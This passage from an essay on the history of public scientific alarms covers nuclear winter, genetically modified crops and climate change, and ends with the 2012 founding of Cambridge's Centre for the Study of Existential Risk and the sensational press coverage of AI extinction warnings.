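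Officials also took the danger seriously in private. Portside (2024) describes an internal 1983 study in which scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, found that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30°C. The National Security Archive (2022) collected documents that include a 1988 interagency study projecting severe disruption of food production. President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". In an interview included in a Retro Report film, he said that a nuclear war might have no winner "because we would wipe out the Earth as we know it".

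None of this changed the Reagan administration's plans. People can believe a warning and still reject the policy proposed in response, especially when the same person offers both. The Pentagon's 1985 report accepted that a nuclear war might wreck the climate, but concluded that this strengthened the case for its existing policy of preventing war through deterrence. Reagan used the same danger to argue for his missile defense program. Sagan told a House hearing that he would have given the Pentagon report a D if a student had written it. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense, replied that he had heard no science from Sagan, only a "shallow, demagogic" policy statement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*.

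The best evidence that nuclear winter research had a real effect comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who said in 2000 that the work of Soviet and American modelers had been a great stimulus to act. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said it affected his own thinking about the arms race. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating an entire class of nuclear missiles.

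But Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending to help a failing economy, and politicians tend to remember their decisions as principled. American intelligence analysts admitted in 1984 that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed about nuclear winter, according to The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*. Soviet officials publicly used the theory to demand American concessions, but they prosecuted Vladimir Brodsky, a peace activist who had tried to tell ordinary Russians about it.

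Historians are cautious about how much nuclear winter influenced policy. Badash (2009), in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, judged the theory plausible but thought it did little to shape policy. Rubinson agrees that Congress largely ignored it, but counts it among the many causes of the Cold War's end because some Soviet leaders listened. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that it significantly affected the arms reductions of the late 1980s. The evidence for its influence is mostly what leaders said, and nobody has shown that either side changed a weapons plan because of it.

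### The return of the research

Publications on nuclear winter peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987 and almost stopped from 1994 to 2006. They resumed in 2007, when Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others used modern climate models to study a war between India and Pakistan. The researchers found that explosions totaling little more than one megaton could cool the planet by about 1.25°C for years and reduce rainfall by 10 percent. The same group found cooling of 7 to 8°C for a war on the Cold War scale.

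Other scientists still dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. A team at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, modeled the India–Pakistan war in 2018 and found no nuclear winter. The older group objected that the fire Los Alamos modeled was not typical of a dense city. Livermore scientists then found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but it faded sooner than the older group expected. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after an India–Pakistan war and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Their calculation starts with soot already in the stratosphere, so it does not resolve the dispute.

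Congress ordered a new review in the defense act for 2021. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), contains no new modeling and reaches no conclusion about how cold the world would get. Its committee noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have, and recommended that agencies run different models on the same scenarios and compare the results. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members at the launch urged researchers to spend less time on extreme cases. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted to create a panel of 21 scientists on the effects of nuclear war, due to report in 2027. Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

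The 1983 publicity probably helped research at first. Over the next eight years, more than 25 researchers in four countries produced eleven comprehensive studies, funded partly by the US Defense and Energy departments. Some of that work would have happened anyway, since the government was already funding studies of how a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere. But Congress would have had less reason to demand reports from the Pentagon if voters had never heard of nuclear winter.

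The publicity's role in the long gap is harder to establish. Scouras and colleagues mainly blame the end of the Cold War, which made a large nuclear war seem unlikely and reduced interest in nuclear weapons generally. They add that the mixture of science and politics gave some officials "a ready excuse" to ignore the findings. An essay republished by Energy Skeptic complains that many military and political leaders, if they think about nuclear winter at all, still consider it a theory that scientists debunked in the 1980s. Sagan's campaign made the subject easier to dismiss, but the research would probably have lost its funding after 1991 anyway.

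Concern about ozone lasted through years of little public attention because Congress had given NASA and the EPA continuing duties. For nuclear winter, Congress mostly asked for reports, which officials could deliver and file away. Downs expected issues that had been through his cycle to have something to sustain them after public attention moved on, but nuclear winter had little. After the Pentagon reports of the mid-1980s, Congress did not order another major study for more than thirty years.

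## Genetically modified crops: alarm that shaped law although key claims failed

Warnings about nuclear winter reached a huge audience but changed little policy. Several of the best-known warnings about genetically modified crops were wrong or poorly supported, yet the laws Europe passed during the alarm are still in force. The alarm began in the 1970s, when scientists warned the public about their own research.

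### The scientists' own warning

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that caused tumors in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object because he feared that the combined genes might get into *E. coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg put the work on hold, but by 1973 other researchers were splicing genes into *E. coli*. The technique became known as recombinant DNA, and people worried that it could turn a harmless microbe into one that resisted antibiotics, produced a toxin or caused cancer.

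In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international meeting could consider the risks, and they complied. About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, with 16 journalists watching. Their difficulty, Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, was that the experiments that looked most dangerous were also the ones that could show whether the danger was real. They voted to resume work under strict safeguards, with only four or five against. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Fredrickson directed from 1975, issued detailed guidelines in 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the highest safety level called for airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the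 way out.

The argument spread beyond scientists in June 1976, when a Boston weekly ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", about a planned laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings and warned, according to Time's *Doomsday*, that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." The city council halted the research for several months while a board of residents studied the hazards. In early 1977 the council let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones.

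Congress came closer to passing a harsh law. The journalist Walter Sullivan reported that Senator Edward Kennedy's bill was advancing while many of the scientists who had first raised the alarm were becoming convinced that the research was safe. They lobbied against the bill's strictest provisions, and no federal law passed. The NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and had lifted most of them by about 1982. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

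Twenty years after the Asilomar meeting, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. They thought scientists had gained from being open about the risks, because officials agreed to rules that could loosen as knowledge grew. Both had helped organize the meeting, so they were judging their own work, but the record mostly supports them. The NIH had adopted the meeting's recommendations as interim rules within a day, and Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980. Their false alarm seems to have done them little harm, probably because they admitted from the start that they did not know how large the risk was, and then said publicly that it was smaller than they had feared.

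Some of the local rules remained after the fear had faded. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, counts ninety communities around Boston that had their own recombinant DNA regulations by 2024. Biotechnology companies came to welcome such rules because they made a frightened town less likely to suddenly block a new facility. Berg and Singer were less happy with the regulation of crops. Regulators had learned to treat the technique itself as the hazard, so a plant with one known genetic change faced stricter requirements than a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones.

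### Potatoes, butterflies and mad cows

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that genetically modified potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes carried a gene for a lectin, a protein meant to protect them from insects and worms. As with nuclear winter, the public heard the conclusion before other scientists could check the work. The institute suspended Pusztai and did not renew his contract. In 1999 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the data and found the experiment too flawed to support any conclusion.

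Pusztai and a colleague, Stanley Ewen, published a narrower claim in *The Lancet* more than a year after the broadcast. According to *Science, safety, and trust*, the rats' stomach lining thickened both when they ate potatoes modified to produce the lectin and when they ate ordinary potatoes with the lectin added. Only an effect on the small intestine was specific to the modified potatoes, and the two scientists attributed it to the insertion of the gene. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* notes that nobody ever submitted these potatoes for approval, so they never entered the food supply.

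In May 1999 *Nature* published a short Cornell University laboratory study in which some monarch caterpillars ate milkweed leaves dusted with pollen from corn engineered to make its own insecticide. Within four days 44 percent of them had died, while all the caterpillars on other leaves survived. The study did not measure how much pollen caterpillars encounter outdoors. American and Canadian teams later measured this and reported in 2001 that the amount was usually too small to harm them and that the risk to monarch populations was negligible. One type of corn had much more toxic pollen, but farmers planted little of it and it was already leaving the market. The Cornell team's warning was reasonable at the time and prompted the later research.

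Meanwhile, British newspapers were writing about "Frankenstein food". The similar term "Frankenfood" comes from a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*. When Prime Minister Tony Blair made it known in February 1999 that he ate genetically modified food and thought it safe, the *Daily Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster" on its front page.

Blair's reassurance was weak mainly because of BSE, or mad cow disease. For years British ministers had told the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* judges that the crisis "irreparably damaged" the public's relationship with food safety organizations. It gave people a good reason to distrust official promises about food, although it was no evidence about the safety of modified potatoes or corn. False reassurance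 can undermine credibility just as a false alarm can, and in Britain the people warning about modified food benefited from the government's loss of credibility without having earned any trust themselves.

Food retailers gave in before the government did. In March 1999 Marks & Spencer banned modified ingredients, and Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco followed.

### The moratorium and the laws that followed

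The European Union (EU) had required approval for the release of modified organisms since 1990. After October 1998 it stopped approving new modified crops, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until stricter rules were in place. This became known as the de facto moratorium because no law declared it. The halt began several months before the worst British headlines, so they cannot have started it, but they made it politically damaging to end.

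In 2001 the EU passed a law on releasing modified organisms. In 2003 it added two regulations that required companies to get approval for modified food, label it and trace it through the supply chain. The EU resumed approvals with a few products in the spring of 2004, after the United States had challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization. According to Nisbet and Huge, thirty others were still blocked.

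Those rules stayed in place as evidence of safety accumulated. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 25 years of EU-funded research and found that biotechnology was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies examined about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were worse for human health than conventional ones.

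The most famous later claim of harm came in 2012, when the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported that rats developed tumors and died early after two years of eating modified corn or drinking water with the weedkiller used on it. Journalists could see the paper early only if they promised not to consult other scientists. *GMOs in animal agriculture* lists several flaws in the study, including its use of only 20 control animals, compared with 180 treated ones, and of a strain of rat that often develops tumors by age two anyway. A two-year Japanese study with 50 animals in each group had found no harm. The journal retracted Séralini's paper in 2013 because the results were inconclusive, though it found no fraud, and another journal republished it in 2014.

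Kenya banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012, and its health minister cited Séralini's study. The cabinet did not lift the ban until 2022, nine years after the study was retracted. Gerasimova (2017) argues in *Advocacy Science* that both Pusztai's and Séralini's claims had significant political effects and contributed to bans on modified crops.

A group can therefore keep its influence over law long after it has lost credibility with scientists. Once a law exists, its supporters don't have to keep proving the claim that helped to pass it. They only have to prevent a majority for repeal, and few politicians wanted to campaign for food that voters distrusted. This influence did not depend on policy credibility in the usual sense, because Blair's government never accepted Pusztai's findings and officials were responding to voters and shops. People who warn about extinction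 from AI would find it harder to gain influence this way, because shoppers can refuse a modified tomato but have no similar way to refuse a risk that someone else's AI system creates.

The EU has now relaxed part of the system. New genomic techniques, mainly gene editing, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing rules covered plants made with newer techniques of this kind. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted in June, exempts edited plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. Plants with more complex edits stay under the older rules, with some adjustments, as do plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide, however small the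 edit. The new rules apply from July 2028, according to GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted* (2026).

The regulation does not relax the requirements for crops with genes from unrelated species, the kind people protested against in 1999. According to its preamble, these crops "might bear specific risks" and nothing indicates that the requirements for them need to change.

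### Why American coverage stayed small

Rules in the United States barely changed, although the same scientific claims were made there and the monarch study was American. To find out why, Nisbet and Huge studied 767 articles that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published between 1978 and 2004. Coverage rose to 31 articles in 1987, fell below 20 a year for most of the 1990s and peaked at 155 in 2000. This followed the rise and fall that Downs described, but the peak was low compared with the 463 articles the same newspapers ran in 2000 about unsafe Firestone tires.

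Part of their explanation is which agencies handled the issue. In 1986 the Reagan administration, worried that Congress might pass a special law, divided responsibility among the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture. The agencies were to judge the finished product under existing laws, not the technique used to make it. The FDA later ruled that it could not consider social and economic effects in its decisions. Scientists and companies had good access to these agencies, while consumer and environmental groups had little. Monsanto, the largest company in the field, also ran a worldwide publicity campaign in the mid-1990s.

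The opponents' best opportunity came in 2000 with StarLink, a modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed because it might cause allergies. Larry Bohlen, an environmentalist working with a coalition called Genetically Engineered Food Alert, sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them. He took the result to a *Washington Post* reporter. Kraft recalled its taco shells nationwide, and the corn's developer, Aventis, lost an estimated $100 million. But the disputed presidential election soon drew news coverage away from the story, and regulation changed very little. Representative Dennis Kucinich introduced labeling bills year after year, and they all failed.

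Nisbet and Huge also scored how prominent each theme was in each article, from 0 (absent) to 2 (the main focus). Regulatory detail averaged at least 1 in four of the six periods they studied, and market news was also prominent. Ethics averaged 0.02 in the first period, 1980 to 1987, and never rose above 0.38 after that. Scientific uncertainty was the one dramatic theme that got much attention. Even during the StarLink period, business reporters wrote 32 percent of the articles and political reporters only 12 percent. In 2001, the same newspapers ran nearly 500 articles on stem cell research, and political reporters wrote a quarter of them.

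Nisbet and Huge conclude that technical coverage helped keep the conflict small. The low level of conflict could also explain the technical coverage, since editors have little reason to send political reporters to cover an issue that politicians are ignoring. The absence of a food scandal like BSE in the United States may also have limited conflict. A study of two newspapers in one country cannot separate these explanations. But the contrast with Europe suggests that the law depended less on the strength of the scientific claims than on who could take part in making it and how much people trusted their regulators.

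### Corporate control and choice

Many opponents would say that studies of rats and butterflies miss their point, because they objected to a few companies owning patents on seeds or wanted to choose what they ate. No toxicology study can refute either concern. The objection is older than the crops. In 1975 the group Science for the People wrote to the Asilomar meeting that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". According to Nisbet and Huge, European policy gave heavy weight to social and economic effects, and consumer and labor groups had a say in it early on.

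This argument works well for labels, which give people a choice whether or not the food is dangerous, but less well for the moratorium and the approval system, which governments justified largely as protection against possible harm to health and the environment. Campaigners who cared most about corporate power also benefited from the health scares, because these were easier to explain in a headline than patent law.

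Control of seeds remained an issue in the 2026 reform. A statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused the European Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Companies will be able to patent edited plants, but not traits that occur in nature, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). Lawmakers also added safeguards against market concentration and kept farmers' right to save and replant seed.

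## Climate change: repeated waves and a record of failed predictions

Opponents of genetically modified crops won laws that stayed in force after several of their best-known claims were discredited. By contrast, climate scientists' main prediction came true, but many of the US legislators whose support they needed stopped believing them. Climate change has also drawn repeated waves of attention since the 1980s, so critics can cite many old warnings when they dispute new ones.

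### Hansen's testimony and the later waves

In November 1987 James Hansen, who led a group of climate modelers at NASA, told a Senate committee that within 20 years the Earth would be warmer than at any time in the past 100,000 years. Few reporters took notice. Hansen suggested to Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing might be more effective in hot weather, and they scheduled the next one for the summer. On June 23, 1988, during a severe drought, the temperature in Washington reached a record high. Hansen testified "with 99% confidence" that a long-term warming trend was under way, and said he strongly suspected the greenhouse effect was the cause.

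Some news reports wrongly said Hansen was virtually certain that the greenhouse effect had caused the drought. Articles on global warming in five major American newspapers rose from roughly two per newspaper in 1987 to about twenty in 1988, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026). Several respected scientists publicly rebuked Hansen. Stephen Schneider, who had helped revise the nuclear winter theory two years earlier, worried that media exaggeration would lead people to dismiss climate science as soon as a cold, wet season arrived.

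The next winter was particularly cold, and coverage declined. But it settled well above its level of the early 1980s, as Downs would have expected, and people kept worrying. In May 1989, 63 percent of Americans told Gallup that they worried about global warming a great deal or a fair amount. Hansen also remained prominent in the news. Between 1985 and 1991, stories on the issue mentioned or quoted him more than twice as often as anyone else.

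Members of Congress introduced some 32 climate bills in response to the summer of 1988. In 1990 they passed a law that set up a federal research program and required regular assessments of the science but did not limit emissions. Limits would have affected almost everything that burns coal, oil or gas, whereas the first ozone law had mainly affected spray cans.

Most later waves of news coverage coincided with a disaster, a film or a diplomatic meeting. Coverage fell in the mid-1990s, rose briefly for the Kyoto conference of 1997, and rose again after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. In North American newspapers it peaked in 2007, dropped to about a third of that level, and then spiked around the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009. By 2011 US newspaper coverage had returned to its 2005 level.

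Attention began rising again around 2019, when several million people joined a youth strike and the protest group Extinction Rebellion blocked traffic in London. Coverage in traditional media then fell by 38 percent between 2021 and 2025, even as warming accelerated. This latest fall is hard to explain as a penalty for false alarms, because the harm scientists had predicted was becoming easier to see.

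### Who was quoted as attention rose and fell

Trumbo (1996), in *Constructing climate change*, analyzed a decade of climate coverage in five national newspapers. Before 1988, journalists relied mainly on scientists, and about three-quarters of the articles described the problem and its causes. By the early 1990s, journalists were writing many more articles, and they relied mainly on politicians and interest groups. More than half of these articles dealt with proposed remedies or moral judgments.

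McComas and Shanahan (1999), in *Telling Stories About Global Climate Change*, looked for the same kind of change in *New York Times* and *Washington Post* coverage between 1980 and 1995. Stories about danger and consequences were most prominent while attention was rising. Once attention leveled off, disagreements among scientists and the cost of dealing with the problem became more prominent. Cost remained prominent as attention fell.

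This order resembles the stages Downs described. It also suggests a problem with relying on press attention, because scientists have the most control over the story when few people are reading it. By the time governments consider spending money, other people are doing most of the talking, and some of them have a reason to question the scientists. In 1989, for example, large oil and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars over the next decade casting doubt on the need for action.

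Journalists' habits helped people who doubted climate change. Boykoff's study of American newspapers and television from 1988 to 2004 argues that reporters' preference for drama, novelty and personalities encouraged them to balance one side against the other. Up to 1994, major newspapers cited respected climate scientists considerably more often than a small group of critics linked to conservative think tanks. After 1995, they cited the two groups about equally, even though the evidence for warming had become stronger.

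### The cooling story of 1975

In a 2003 Senate speech, James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who called global warming a hoax, used a 1975 *Newsweek* article against climate scientists. The article, "The Cooling World," had warned that falling temperatures might drastically reduce food production. Inhofe argued that if scientists had been wrong about cooling, people had no reason to believe them about warming.

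*The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) surveyed journal papers from 1965 to 1979 on how the climate might change over the coming decades or century. Seven papers pointed toward cooling, 44 toward warming, and 20 were neutral. Researchers cited the warming papers about six times as often as the cooling ones. Even the *Newsweek* article named four scientists without attributing a forecast to any of them.

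The count depends on how the three classified each paper, and many papers examined a single influence on the climate without making a forecast. But the difference is too large for a few disputed cases to reverse. The cooling story also had some basis. Average temperatures had been falling since the 1940s, mostly in the Northern Hemisphere. In 1971 Schneider and a colleague calculated that a fourfold increase in airborne particles could trigger an ice age. Critics soon found flaws in the calculation, and Schneider helped correct it.

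So scientists were blamed almost thirty years later for a prediction that few of them had made. Someone who read *Newsweek* in 1975 could honestly remember being warned about cooling, and would have had no easy way to check what the journals said. Some quotations also became more alarming when people repeated them. Peterson and colleagues found that James Schlesinger, a former energy secretary, had quoted a 1972 report as saying that the present warm period should be ending, but had omitted its statement that the next ice age was "some 20,000 years from now".

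Hansen's critics focused on his worst case, much as Sagan's had focused on his coldest figure for nuclear winter. In 1988 Hansen presented three scenarios for future emissions, and the middle one turned out closest to what happened. The climatologist Patrick Michaels later claimed that Hansen had exaggerated the warming by 450 percent, but he compared only the worst scenario with the record. The forecast for the middle scenario matched the actual warming until 2005, ran well ahead of it for some years, and came close again after 2015.

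The effect on policy is less clear. The cooling story gave people who already doubted the scientists an argument, but nobody seems to have shown that it changed a legislator's vote. Inhofe would almost certainly have opposed limits on emissions without the *Newsweek* article.

### Forecasts of catastrophe with a date attached

Some climate forecasts have failed. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) examined predictions of climate catastrophe. According to their university, Carnegie Mellon, they collected 79 made since the first Earth Day in 1970, and 48 had expired by the end of 2020. The forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned it far more often than others, so a careful forecast from a scientist was likely to get less attention than a confident one from a campaigner or celebrity.

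Rode and Fischbeck argue that scientists who try to appear unanimous may make the danger seem more serious but undermine their own credibility. This is a plausible inference, but they report no measured fall in trust among people who had heard an expired forecast. Their results concern how visible the forecasts were and how people worded them.

Apocalyptic forecasts are also hard to judge by their record. Rode and Fischbeck point out that such a forecast can only be observed when it fails, because if one had come true, there might be nobody left to count it. A list of past failures is therefore weaker evidence about the next forecast than it would be for a weather forecaster. It still counts against people who gave a date and expressed no doubt about it.

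Other statements sound like forecasts but are deadlines for action. In March 2009 Prince Charles said the world had less than 100 months to change its behavior before it risked catastrophic climate change. He was claiming that by 2017 it would be too late to avoid the risk, which nobody could observe directly, so the lack of a visible catastrophe that year did not prove him wrong.

The best-known deadline, 2030, has not yet passed. In 2018 the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, reported that emissions would have to fall sharply by 2030 to keep warming within a strict limit. Journalists shortened this to "12 years left" to avoid catastrophe. The panel did not predict a disaster in 2030, but many people who remember only the headline will probably think it did.

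### The leaked emails of 2009

In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen summit, someone published more than a thousand emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics seized on phrases such as "trick" and "hide the decline" as proof of fraud, and called the affair Climategate. Several investigations found that the scientists had sometimes failed to share data properly, but that their results were sound.

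An accusation of fraud is more serious than one of exaggeration, so it might be expected to reduce trust more than a failed forecast would. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compares a survey of 2,164 American adults in the autumn of 2008 with a survey of another 1,001 at the turn of 2010. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by 9 points, to 74 percent, which was still well above the shares who trusted television weather reporters (56 percent) and Al Gore (47 percent).

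Only 29 percent of American adults had heard of the emails, and about a quarter had followed the news about them at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53 percent, or roughly 13 percent of all adults, said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists. Among people who had followed the story, 80 percent of conservatives said they trusted scientists less, compared with 9 percent of liberals. These figures come from only about 240 people, but a 71-point gap is far too large to be due to sampling error.

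The emails probably do not account for the whole 9-point fall. Between the two surveys, unemployment rose sharply and press coverage of climate change fell. In other polls, belief in global warming had started to decline months before the emails appeared. People are also not very good at explaining why their opinions have changed, and a conservative who already distrusted climate scientists might well have named the emails as a reason.

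The loss did not last, at least on average. Leiserowitz and colleagues report that 76 percent of Americans trusted scientists on global warming by May 2011. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, puts the share with at least moderate trust in what scientists say about the environment at 72 percent in 2006 and 74 percent in 2020. In June 2010 only 9 percent of Americans said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. The 2006 and 2020 surveys could miss a dip in between, but they rule out lasting damage to the average. Internet searches suggest the same. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) describes a burst of searches after the emails that soon returned to its earlier level.

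### Experiments with frightening messages

Unlike the history of climate coverage, experiments can separate the effect of an alarming message from everything else happening at the time, because researchers randomly assign who reads it. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) suspected that dire warnings backfire with people who believe the world is basically fair, because a disaster that harms innocent children contradicts that belief and they can protect it by denying the disaster.

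In their first experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read a news-style article on global warming. The articles began identically but ended with either devastating consequences or possible technological solutions. Students who read the hopeful ending became less skeptical, while those who read the dire ending became more skeptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences that presented the world as either just or unjust and then watched a frightening video about warming. Those who had unscrambled the "just" sentences were more skeptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

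That makes 142 people in all, so the result needed a much larger test. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven messages and exercises with a control group among 59,440 people in 63 countries. A deliberately gloomy message about the effects of climate change raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other approach. The largest increases in belief in climate change (2.3 percent) and support for climate policies (2.6 percent) came from other approaches.

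The researchers also gave participants a tedious task that paid for real trees, to test whether they would make an effort. None of the eleven approaches increased the number of trees, and several reduced it. The benefits were also largely limited to people who already accepted climate change. Gloomy messages therefore seem much more effective at generating further coverage than at getting people to make sacrifices.

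The 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which an ice age arrives almost at once, provided a test outside the laboratory. About a tenth of American adults saw it. Surveys found that viewers in the United States, Britain and Germany were slightly more open to political action, though German viewers also became more skeptical about climate change, perhaps because they knew the film was inaccurate. American opinion as a whole did not measurably change.

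These studies show how people respond to an alarming message at the time, which matters for winning support. None followed people for years to see whether they discounted the next warning, so the studies cannot establish whether a wave of such messages reduces the credibility of the people behind it.

### When one party stops listening

The most important change in American opinion on climate change was a widening gap between the parties, which is not visible in national averages. In 2001, according to the American Institute of Physics, 60 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. In 2010 the figures were 70 and 42 percent. The gap had grown from 11 points to 28, while the midpoint between the parties had barely moved. The Kyoto campaign of 1997 had produced a similar but smaller split within a few months.

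Climate scientists lost more credibility with elected politicians than with voters. Three-quarters of the public still trusted them, but by 2010 nearly all Republican politicians, including some who had once warned about climate change, either avoided the subject or openly doubted the science. Inhofe called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. The House of Representatives passed the first major climate bill in American history in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate.

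Alarming coverage may have contributed to this, but it was probably not the main cause. People in other rich countries heard similar warnings, and in all but a handful of those countries, few political leaders denied the risk. In the United States, one study found that the parties' voters began to diverge sharply on the environment around 1992, and attributed this to conservative leaders turning against environmentalism. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and that year's Rio Earth Summit made environmental regulation look like the next large threat to free markets. Fossil fuel companies had their own reasons to encourage this view.

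The messenger also seems to have mattered. Gore was a famous advocate, but he was also a former Democratic vice president, and conservative media accused him of inventing the problem for personal gain. Scholars Strategy Network's *Competing Media Stories and U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change* describes how, by 2007, ABC was giving growing prominence to reports of approaching tragedy, while Fox News, which had barely covered the subject before, had begun featuring stories about a hoax by self-serving scientists. More coverage could then widen the gap between the two audiences, because each was getting a different story.

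Later waves won over many people, but mostly those already close to agreeing. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of American adults whom researchers classed as "alarmed" about global warming rose from 11 to 25 percent. The share classed as "dismissive" was 11 percent in both years.

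## The 2012 wave: a Cambridge research center and the Terminator headlines

By 2012, people who warned about extinction from AI had no measurements behind their warnings and hardly any audience, unlike climate scientists, who had decades of measurements and had already reached most people with at least one warning.

### A small circle before 2012

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about a machine more intelligent than any human. Such a machine could design even better machines, so Good expected an "intelligence explosion" and thought people would never need to invent anything else. He believed human survival depended on building the machine, so he did not mean this as a warning.

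By the early 2000s a few people saw the same prospect as a danger. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that destroys humanity because its only goal is to make paperclips. In 2005 he became the founding director of Oxford's new Future of Humanity Institute. In California, a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute worked almost entirely on this danger. The press rarely mentioned any of this. Brigitte Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, found no British newspaper article that used the phrase "existential risk" in connection with AI before October 2007, when the *Daily Telegraph* wrote about a BBC series on the future.

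Many scientists had not thought about the subject either. In August 2011 Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, told a Copenhagen conference that people would soon build an AI superior to themselves and that it might wipe them out. A physicist who heard him wanted to offer an intelligent reply but admitted in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) to not knowing much about the topic.

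That summer in Copenhagen, Tallinn also shared a taxi with Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalls Tallinn saying he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price knew the argument but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone from the software business. In Cambridge, he introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had been writing about threats from new technology since 2003, though he worried mostly about biotechnology.

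### What the founders said

On November 25, 2012, the University of Cambridge announced that the three men were proposing a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It would study dangers from biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence". Price expected intelligence to escape "the constraints of biology" "this century or next", and said that failing to prepare could be disastrous. He said he wanted research because nobody could predict this with certainty. He compared our possible position to that of gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their habitat, not because humans hate them.

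Price also anticipated the reaction. He conceded that the idea could seem like science fiction, but argued that researchers would add to the danger if they avoided a real risk for that reason. He wanted to lend the subject Cambridge's respectability.

The founders made sober claims and gave no dates that could later prove wrong. But the university's announcement helped set the tone of the coverage. It listed AI last among the dangers, yet most of it was about AI. It mentioned that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and it included Tallinn's remark about cancer.

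### What the newspapers printed

The BBC ran the story the next day under the headline *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, above a picture of the robot from the *Terminator* films. It reported that the scientists considered it "dangerous" to dismiss fears of a robot uprising, with only the word "dangerous" in quotation marks. Further down, it quoted Price talking about something quite different, "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

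Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* announced a center for "Terminator studies". The Register, a British technology site, ran the headline "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES", and added that "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer". This presented as fact something that Tallinn, according to the university, had said he felt only in his pessimistic moments. Price wrote two months later that he had seen no strong case for being so pessimistic, and that Tallinn wasn't always that pessimistic either.

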